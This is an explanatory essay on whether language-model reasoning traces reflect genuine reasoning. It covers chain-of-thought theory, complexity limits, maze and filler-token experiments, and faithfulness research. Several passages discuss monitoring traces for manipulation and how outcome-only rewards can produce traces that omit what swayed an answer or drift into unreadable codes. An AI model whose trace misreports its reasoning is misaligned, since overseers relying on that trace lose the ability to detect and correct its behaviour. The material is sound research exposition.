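# Do reasoning traces in language models show genuine reasoning, and how does architecture affect the answer?

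## What a reasoning trace is, and three questions about it

A large language model is a program that answers a question by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Since 2022, researchers and ordinary users have got better answers on arithmetic, logic and programming by having models write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train models to do this without prompting. The text between the question and the final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). Traces read like a person's rough working, in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, corrects a slip and starts again, so it is natural to take them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

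Researchers disagree about whether reasoning traces show genuine reasoning. Some hold that the model does its reasoning in the written steps. Others think the extra text helps the model but doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Still others think nobody can settle the question for language models in general, because the answer depends on how a particular model is built and what software surrounds it. Much of the disagreement comes from people treating different questions as one, and separating those questions requires a rough idea of how a model produces text.

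### From question to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word is usually a single token, but a long number may split in awkward places. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) put spaces between the digits of its sums for this reason. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the lists, drawing on those for earlier tokens. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes.

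A standard model has a fixed number of layers and puts every token through all of them, whether the next token is the "of" in "cup of tea" or the answer to a sum. Nye and colleagues thought this partly explained why models of the time struggled with long calculations, because a model that must answer in one pass cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. Some newer designs loosen this restriction by repeating layers or carrying forward intermediate results that they don't write out.

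*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the alternative with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? If the model has to reply at once, the passes that produce the number must process all three quantities, subtract and add, with nothing written down in between. In the paper's illustration, the model answers 27. If the model writes out steps instead, it produces "23 − 20 = 3", and the pass that yields the "3" has to do only one subtraction. The 3 is now part of the text, so later passes read it just as they read the question, and "3 + 6 = 9" requires only an addition. The model then copies the 9 into the answer.

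In that account the written 3 carries the result of one small calculation to the next. Nye and colleagues designed their "scratchpads" to work this way. Their training example for 29 + 57 has the model write the 6, record a carry of 1, and then add 2, 5 and the carry. If somebody changed the 3 to a 4 before the model went on, the mechanism would allow it to write "4 + 6 = 10". The model could also still write 9, since the original numbers are in the question.

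It also leaves open what a reader can learn from the written 3. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens of a trace as a state, meaning the information a process needs to continue, and warns against treating them as a log of what has already happened. A bookmark is a state of this kind, because it lets you resume a novel but doesn't record how you read the first half. Different computations can also lead to the same state. A model could arrive at the 3 by something like subtraction, or because a near-identical problem appeared many times in its training text.

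### How models came to write traces

In 2021 Nye and colleagues taught models to use a scratchpad, mostly by training them on worked calculations, though on some tasks a few examples in the prompt were enough to improve results. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues at Google used prompting alone, and applied it to word problems and common-sense questions in everyday language. They put a handful of worked examples before the question (eight for most of their arithmetic tests), each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the format. A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer was enough to produce a trace, and they then used a second prompt to get the final answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that a trace suggests how the model "might have arrived at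 a particular answer", but they left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says this training used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Traces have since become routine. Customers cannot switch them off on several of the newest Claude models, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem.

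### What the training rewards

OpenAI described its method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the details matter for how much one should expect of a trace. For each training question, the first model in the series, R1-Zero, writes 16 complete outputs, every one with its own trace. A program rewards an output for reaching the correct answer and, separately, for placing the trace between the required tags. Each output i then receives a score relative to its group,

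A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Say all 16 outputs have their tags in order and 4 have the right answer. The tag reward cancels out, the 4 correct outputs score about +1.7 each, and the other 12 about −0.6. Training then shifts the network so that outputs like the 4 become more probable.

The score applies to the whole output, trace and answer together. Suppose two outputs for the apple problem both end in 9. In one, the network did the subtraction and addition as written. In the other, it had in effect arrived at 9 before writing the first step, and the written steps did not contribute to the answer. Both outputs earn the same score because, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, this type of reward depends only on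 the final answer.

When a problem is too long for a single pass, training will still favour outputs with useful traces, because they will be right more often. But a useful trace can omit the phrase in the question that swayed the answer, and the score would not reflect the omission. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, says reinforcement learning might give models an incentive to describe themselves accurately, but he thinks the chances "are not very high".

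DeepSeek later shaped the traces directly, because R1-Zero's mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the finished R1, the company first trained on thousands of examples written in a conversational style, which is part of why R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. Both changes made the traces easier to follow, but neither involved checking whether a trace matched the computation behind it.

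### The raw trace and the displayed summary

Most people who use these systems never see a raw trace. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed users a model-generated summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace. If staff were to monitor traces for signs of manipulation, for example, the company could not also train the model to keep them presentable, and it did not want to show customers unpolished traces. OpenAI's case for monitoring assumed that the trace was "faithful and legible".

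The other large American developers do much the same. Anthropic tells developers that they are "never" shown "the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary they see, and the company's newest models return no thinking text by default, though customers still pay for every token of the full trace. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, in which users see summaries and prices are based on the full text. Most of the models that do show their full traces are ones that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's R1 is one, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to deal with the unedited traces of the company's own downloadable models.

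Text described as a model's chain of thought can be a summary of it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought. The release was a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary may be excellent mathematics, but it is less direct evidence of how the model works, because if a reason is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser left it out.

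### Three questions

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is reaching a conclusion through linked steps that support it. This definition combines a logical claim, that the steps support the conclusion, with a causal claim, that the person reached the conclusion by following them. A textbook proof satisfies the logical claim even if its author found the result another way. People also tend to expect that anyone who can reason will cope when the problem changes.

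Asking whether the reasoning in a trace is genuine raises at least three questions. Would changing the trace change the answer? Does the trace describe what influenced the answer? Does the process still work on unfamiliar problems? In people, these three properties do not always occur together.

A written explanation can affect a decision without accurately reporting the reasons for it. A woman deciding whether to take a job might list points for and against, then accept because there are more points in favour. Her decision depends on the list, since she would have declined if four of those points had been removed. But she found so many points in favour because her closest friend works there, and the list doesn't mention the friend. By contrast, a doctor who recognises shingles at a glance and afterwards writes "diagnosed from the appearance of the rash" has given an accurate reason, but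 she would have made the same diagnosis without writing the note. A trace written after the answer is settled, like the doctor's note, is called a post-hoc trace. The term refers only to when the reason was written down, so a post-hoc reason may be true or false.

The ability to solve new problems can vary separately from whether someone needs written steps and whether they describe their method accurately. A pupil who has learned long division by rote may need every line he writes and describe exactly what he did, yet be unable to divide by a decimal. A fluent English speaker can tell at once whether any of endless new sentences is good English, without writing anything down. But when asked how she knows, she may cite a rule from school that is not the one her judgements follow.

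Checking the steps for errors answers none of the three questions. Yu and colleagues distinguish traces that an outsider can verify from traces that causally affect the answer, and note that a trace can have either property without the other. A model may write a derivation that anyone can check but that has no effect on its answer, or its answer may depend on steps too vague for anyone to follow.

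### Plausible and faithful

The question about reporting has the largest literature and the most settled vocabulary. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but needs evidence about the model's computation to judge faithfulness.

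In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how a trace can mislead a reader. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It works out the third side as 13 and adds the three to get 30. If the prompt also contained a false line saying that the three lengths add up to 32, the model might copy that figure into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from. Anyone reading the trace would conclude that the model had added wrongly, when the error actually came from the false line in the prompt.

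Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace. Each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, the trace should include every critical cause, and the steps should be sound by the usual standards of inference. They call the four jointly necessary, but they also allow that a faithful trace need not be sound, since the model may have reasoned badly. Soundness does seem unnecessary, because a trace that accurately describes a bad method is faithful to it and useful to someone looking for the error. Requiring dependence would also disqualify the doctor's note about the rash, which is a reason to ask about dependence separately and to use "faithfulness" only for the degree to which a trace states the factors and steps that produced the answer.

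That definition treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and urged the field to adopt a graded one. No trace could list every one of a model's billions of calculations, and Barez and colleagues require only that it include the causally important parts.

Language models easily produce plausible explanations. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, including many worked solutions, and companies then train them further on people's ratings of their replies. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this produces convincing explanations whether or not they are true of the model. Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist and psychologist, writes in Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) that traces sound like a tutor helping a student. She says that listeners can usually assume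 a person's words match their thoughts when they think aloud, but can't assume this of a language model. The assumption sometimes fails for people too, as it did with the woman with the job offer, but it has long been mostly right about them.

Researchers have to test whether a language model's trace matches its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that they can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness through proxies. It adds that each proxy relies on its own assumptions and that the results can vary from one task or model to the next.

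## The view that the written steps carry the reasoning

Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck whether OpenAI's proof of the unit distance problem had relied on anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as a program that checks proofs. Bubeck ruled this out. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said, and people don't use proof checkers when they reason. His answer also reflects a common view of reasoning models, that the model works through a problem in its written steps, as a person would on paper, and that those steps produce the answer.

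The first argument for this view is that traces improve accuracy. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that they do, though she doubts that they are faithful. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of several downloadable reasoning models depends on their traces. They let each model finish its trace, replaced the trace with filler text, and made the model answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four models lost between 52 and 60 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, the largest of them, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for American secondary-school students.

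Losses of that size show that something in the trace helps. Supporters explain why by pointing to how information moves through the network.

### Why long calculations pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of layered network. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), about forty researchers from AI companies and research groups argue that a transformer has to use its trace as working memory to store intermediate results.

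Suppose a transformer has 60 layers and computes an intermediate result at layer 50. Only layers 51 to 60 can use that result, both for the current token and for all later ones, unless it affects which token the model writes. The next pass processes that written token from the first layer up, so all 60 layers can work on it.

In an ordinary transformer, only written tokens carry information from late layers back to early ones, although the upper layers can still read unwritten results from earlier passes. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each needing the one before, the network can perform without writing anything. This limit is called its opaque serial depth. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of such steps must go through the trace at some point. The argument doesn't apply to designs that send unwritten results back to early layers.

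### What one pass can compute

To define "sufficiently long", theorists compare a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine ones and zeros into a single output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. A longer question makes a transformer's circuit wider but no deeper.

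The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains every problem that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length n. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1 and so lets a circuit count in a single step. These circuits can multiply long numbers and sort lists. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that one pass of a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits in its internal calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

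They then asked what the transformer gains from writing t(n) tokens before it answers, where t(n) may grow with the length of the question. Part of their result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. To prove the result, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer in which each token records one step of the machine, and later passes look up the earlier records they need. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

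Other theorists found similar gains under different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that a trace lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

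### Tracking five cups

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. A model receives a list of n swaps, each naming two positions whose cups change places, and must give the final order. Following code often requires the same kind of tracking, with variables that exchange values. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty and puts swaps in the hardest.

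The order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, but doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CABDE. Tracking a light switch is easier, because whether the light ends up on depends only on the number of flips, which a circuit with majority gates can count all at once.

The network could follow the cups in one pass by working out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of this and a thousand take ten, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the network has layers for. With four cups, there is a method that handles a list of any length in a fixed number of rounds, because mathematicians can break the rearrangements of four objects into stages that each come down to counting. That decomposition fails with five cups, and nobody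 knows another method that works in a fixed number of rounds.

With a trace, the model can write the order after each swap. If it starts from ABCDE and the swaps are 1–2, 2–3, 1–5 and 3–4, it writes BACDE, BCADE, ECADB and ECDAB. It needs only the previous line and the next swap to produce each line, so a longer list of swaps makes the trace longer without adding work to each step.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task, in which the model must give the combined effect of n rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement got every answer right, at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the trace with filler, accuracy fell to about one in sixty, the rate expected from guessing. Models trained to answer without a trace could follow more of a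 long list when they had more layers, but they still failed after about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

In one of their experiments, models trained to write the running result less often than after every move did no better than guessing, which is worse than the theory requires. A single pass should be able to combine two moves, so a trace half as long should be enough. The failure must have come from what the networks learned.

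The theory also cannot show that a large model needs a trace for a list of a hundred swaps, because twenty rounds of pairing would cover a million swaps and a large model may well have enough layers for that. He and colleagues also gave their puzzle to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full trace, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the trace, no model scored above 3%, even after four rotations. The models did equally badly without a trace on easier versions that a single pass can in principle solve at any length. So these models depend heavily on their traces for this puzzle, but mainly because they did not learn in training the one-pass methods that their depth would allow.

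Networks often don't learn to do everything they could. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what one pass can compute with the performance of real transformers. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, because an "easy" prediction often rests on a network designed by hand, which training may never find. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result also relies on a hand-built construction. It shows that for every problem in P, some transformer can solve it by writing enough steps, but leaves open whether training on text and rewards will produce that transformer.

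### The unproved assumptions

Most of these results compare classes of problems that nobody has proved to be different. Merrill and Sabharwal's comparisons use three more classes. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of n, as it does when the network combines swaps in pairs. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with roughly enough memory to hold a few positions in the input. NL allows the same memory but also lets the computer make guesses, which are assumed to be right whenever a right guess exists. Its typical problem is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

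| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Assumption needed for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, to rule out tracking the cups |
| About log n | Nothing outside L | L ≠ NL, to rule out the one-way streets |
| About n | The cups, and any other task with a fixed number of possible states | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for this to be a gain over no trace |
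| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | TC⁰ ≠ P, for this to be a gain over no trace |

*LED* (2026) cites a tighter limit for short traces than Merrill and Sabharwal's. Under this limit, a transformer that writes about log n steps is still inside TC⁰. Tracking the cups therefore requires a longer trace if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If the two classes are equal, some circuit of fixed depth could track the cups for any n, though a transformer might still be unable to learn the method.

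AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, which could have affected these assumptions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned how long a computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles, and in November both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. None of the comparisons in the table relies on the refuted hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the November proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

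A result from October is more relevant to the table. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI proved that random choices add nothing to what a computer can do with the small memory that defines L. Random choices are weaker than the lucky guesses allowed in NL, however, so L and NL may still differ. The argument about traces depends mostly on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which He and colleagues called open in September and which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still treated as an assumption in November. It doesn't depend on P versus NP, which was also open in early December, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

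One version of the argument does not depend on a conjecture. If the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as Li and colleagues assumed, it cannot count reliably over a long input, and even the light switch problem becomes too hard. In that problem, the model reads a list in which each entry is either "flip" or "leave", and must work out whether the number of flips is odd. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that circuits of fixed depth without majority gates cannot do this for long lists unless the circuits are enormous. Using a later form of that theorem, He and colleagues show that one pass does barely better than chance on long random lists. A model that writes "on" or "off" after each entry has only one small update to make at a time.

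### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning: necessity, when it can't do the task otherwise, and propensity, when it could manage without a trace but tends to write one anyway. Following five cups through a very long list is a case of necessity for an ordinary transformer. When a current model writes out 23 − 20 = 3 before adding 6, that is probably propensity.

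Ordinary benchmarks contain both problems that a model can solve without a trace and problems that it can solve only with one. On MATH-500, the models that He and colleagues tested still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems without their traces, and the largest model solved the most. The share of problems that a model could solve only with its trace stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, but a differently trained model might solve some of those problems in a single pass.

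Whether a model needs its written steps or writes them from habit affects how far one can rely on traces in future models. Penalising long traces in training might remove habitual steps without lowering the model's scores, but removing steps it needs would make it fail. Korbak and colleagues also expect fewer tasks to require a trace as models become able to do more complex reasoning without one. They note that researchers have often found a model's intentions written plainly in its trace, but that nobody knows how much of this was necessary and how much was habit.

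### From necessary text to meaningful text

Even where a trace is necessary, the argument so far shows only that the model has to write something that carries the intermediate results forward. Five cups can stand in 120 orders. Suppose a model assigned each order its own arbitrary English word, so that "violin" stood for ECADB and "harbour" for ECDAB. After reading "violin" and the swap 3–4, it would write "harbour", and at the end it would translate the last word back into an order. Every theorem above would apply to this trace just as it does to the readable one. The words would store each intermediate order, but a reader would learn nothing from them.

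The theorists accept that a trace may help a model without accurately showing its reasoning. He et al. write that none of their results requires a trace to be faithful or readable. Merrill, who co-wrote a study in which meaningless strings of dots helped a model, told Quanta that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". Korbak et al. add that even a readable trace may leave out some of the relevant reasoning.

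They expect the words to keep their normal meanings because models first learn from human writing. This gives a model what they call a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use words in traces roughly as people do. The cups example shows why a private code would be hard to acquire. A model that has read many worked examples is already likely to follow "ECADB, swap 3 and 4" with "ECDAB". For the code to work, training would have to make matching changes to the passes that write "violin" and the passes that read it. An attempt that used only half of the code would usually fail and earn no reward. Plain text works from the start, so training has more successful plain attempts to reinforce.

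In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke gives another reason for thinking that language matters. He takes reasoning to mean choosing between approaches and noticing when one has gone wrong, and he regards following a fixed procedure as only computation. Traces contain many phrases such as "wait, what if we tried", and adding the word "Wait" to a trace makes a model continue for longer. The word would have roughly the same effect on a person, which is some evidence that it keeps its ordinary use, although a word can prompt a second look without reflecting any doubt inside the model.

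The theory is clearest on the cup task, which by Goedecke's standard is computation rather than reasoning. But Merrill and Sabharwal's result also covers procedures that try one approach, abandon it and go back, because P includes them as long as they finish in a reasonable number of steps. The result can't explain why the model would describe the change of approach in English.

That reason has to come from training, which can change. Korbak and colleagues say that transformers "must" use the trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, but that people can understand it only "by default". They cite earlier research suggesting that models drift away from legible English when training rewards only results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, looks like an early case, though the mixture alone is weak evidence of a private code because words can keep their ordinary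 meanings in a sentence that switches languages.

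## The view that the tokens help without meaning what they say

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, agrees that traces make language models more accurate but doubts that the meaning of the words is the reason. If a model writes "wait, let me check the second case" and then answers correctly, those words may have made the right answer more likely even if the model never checked the second case.

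Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues make this case in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They use "anthropomorphizing" to mean treating the tokens of a trace as if they were a person's thoughts.

Their claim is narrower than the subtitle suggests. They ask whether the prompt and the trace lead logically to the solution, beyond the fact that any added text changes the probabilities of the next token. They don't ask whether the process resembles human thought, and they don't object to research into how the tokens help the model itself. They also leave out the summaries that companies show to customers and the commands that a model sends to other software, since those commands have to mean something to the software. They allow that a trace may contain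 readable reasoning, but they think this could be a "fortuitous coincidence" that comes from similar passages in the training text. A reader who needs to trust an answer should therefore have the answer itself checked.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval". A reasoning model has learned from a huge number of worked solutions, and he thinks it answers a new problem by piecing together something close to what it has seen. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The trace fills the model's context with text that makes a good continuation more probable. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter, though related ones may help. Someone trying to remember an actor's name might recite film titles, some of them wrong, until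 the name comes to her, without having deduced it from the titles.

Kambhampati and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA, a "prompt augmentation", such that

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Training a reasoning model then means teaching it to produce a useful PA for each task. The inequality doesn't require PA to be readable, and they point out that strings of gibberish can get models to ignore their safety training. But a correct derivation also raises the probability of a correct answer, so the inequality also holds if the model reasons in its written steps.

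Kambhampati prefers retrieval because he thinks that, given how language models learn, describing each step of a solution should be much harder than guessing the solution. This is doubtful for long calculations, since the small transformers that tracked the cups failed on long lists unless they wrote out their steps.

Kambhampati and his colleagues also criticise the best-known example of apparent insight in a trace, DeepSeek's report that R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. They argue that a person's "aha" marks a change of mental state, whereas the model's next pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token of input. That is true, but the pass that wrote "aha" may still have detected an error in the earlier lines, and nobody can tell from the word alone whether it did.

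### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned his field about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead himself more than anyone. In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, McDermott advises him to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies the warning to tests named after the skills researchers hope to measure. A program's high score on one dataset can then lead to a headline announcing that computers are getting better than humans at reading.

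"Chain of thought" and "reasoning model" are names of this kind. Kambhampati and colleagues offer "derivational trace" as a neutral substitute, and they think the usual names do harm. In one of their studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the trace or a summary of it.

McDermott's advice applies to both sides, however. A programmer who renames the loop G0034 still has to find out whether it understands anything. "Retrieval" and "mumbling" are also words for what people do with their memories, so Kambhampati's hypothesis needs evidence as much as the view he rejects.

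### Mazes with the wrong directions

Traces written in English are hard to check because they can run for pages and the same sentence may have several readings. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a program can check every line of the trace. Each problem is a 30 by 30 grid in which some cells are walls, and the model must give a legal path from a start cell to a goal.

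The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to the distance to the goal if there were no walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total first. The trace records each time A* adds a cell to the list and each time it explores one.

Valmeekam and colleagues took the design of a small Qwen model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens and set its roughly 380 million parameters at random, so it had no prior training on English. They then trained separate copies on 500,000 mazes each, using Wilson mazes, which have no loops, for some copies and grids with randomly placed walls for others. Within each group, one copy's training data included the correct A* log between each maze and its path. Another copy's data paired each maze with the log from a different maze but kept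 the correct path. They trained a further copy on Wilson mazes and their paths without any logs.

The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each copy solved. Corridor mazes have long passages and few branches, and cave mazes have open chambers and loops.

| Training mazes | Logs in training | Solved: same kind as in training | Solved: corridors | Solved: caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
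| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

On Wilson mazes, the swapped logs helped about as much as the correct ones, and on random walls they helped far more. Yet a log of one maze doesn't show how to solve another, and every trace written by the copies trained on swapped logs was invalid for the maze they were given. The researchers got the same random-wall result when they repeated the experiment from a different random start and when they reshuffled the logs.

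Valmeekam and colleagues also trained copies of the model on mixtures of correct and swapped logs. Accuracy fell when some of the logs were swapped and rose again when nearly all were. They infer that a model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training traces, whether or not the traces are correct.

Among the copies that learned from correct logs, about 2% of the Wilson copy's correct answers and 19% of the random-wall copy's followed an invalid trace, with each copy tested on its own kind of maze. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on Wilson mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved only 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 48% of those correct answers followed an invalid trace. Conversely, in about 8% of the Wilson copy's responses, the trace obeyed all the rules of A* but the model then gave a different path from the one it had just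 found.

One bad entry in thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, so 98% valid traces on familiar mazes is close agreement, and the Wilson copy had clearly learned more than how an A* log looks. But the agreement weakened on longer mazes, and training for correct answers could weaken it further. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the random-wall copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path, its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The Wilson copy's traces stayed about as valid as before.

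Trace length was no better a guide to effort. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson copy wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, but this relationship disappeared on random-wall mazes. The model solved five of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

### From mazes to language

Valmeekam and colleagues made the swap in the training data, which limits what the result can show. The network had half a million examples from which to learn that the log was irrelevant to the path, so it could learn to find the path without using the log it wrote. A model trained on correct logs might still rely on them. Such reliance could explain part of the advantage of the copies trained on swapped logs, because a wrong entry can spoil the answer only if the model uses the log.

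A model that has never read English may also differ from one that has read a large part of the internet. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by taking Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, and training it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* logs written as English sentences. All the trained versions solved at least 98% of new Wilson mazes, including the version that wrote no trace. On corridor mazes, the version with correct traces solved 99.3%, and every one of those answers followed a valid trace. The version with swapped traces solved 76.6%, slightly less than the 78.2% solved by the version with no traces. On caves, swapped traces also gave worse results than no traces, but correct traces didn't help either.

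The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, because Qwen did much better after training on swapped traces than it did originally. But training on paths alone improved it just as much, so the swapped traces added almost nothing. They note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, which would make the version without traces look unusually good. Even so, traces that matched the maze gave the clearest benefit in this model, which is the most like the ones people use.

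*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar limit on grade-school mathematics. Models trained on swapped traces did better than models given filler but worse than models trained on correct traces, and they fell sharply further behind the latter as problems required more operations. This fits the theory of what a model can compute in one pass. Qwen3-8B solved almost every Wilson maze without writing anything first, so that task can't depend on written steps. In a long calculation, each operation needs the result of the one before, and a trace about a different problem doesn't contain that result.

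Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments with language, in which they trained Llama and Qwen models further on question answering and found that incorrect traces led to better answers than correct ones. They also found that the long traces of DeepSeek's R1 were the most useful for training smaller models, although people rated them the least interpretable. These results are more relevant to ordinary reasoning models than the maze results are, but they concern what a model can learn from a trace and don't show whether a finished model uses the meaning of the traces it writes.

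### Dots in place of words

In 2023, researchers found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with meaningless filler before the answer than with no trace at all. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a transformer could ever learn to use such filler. They trained a small Llama model from scratch, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on 10 million examples.

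In the main task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a model that first produced a row of dots was right every time. A model that answered at once was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

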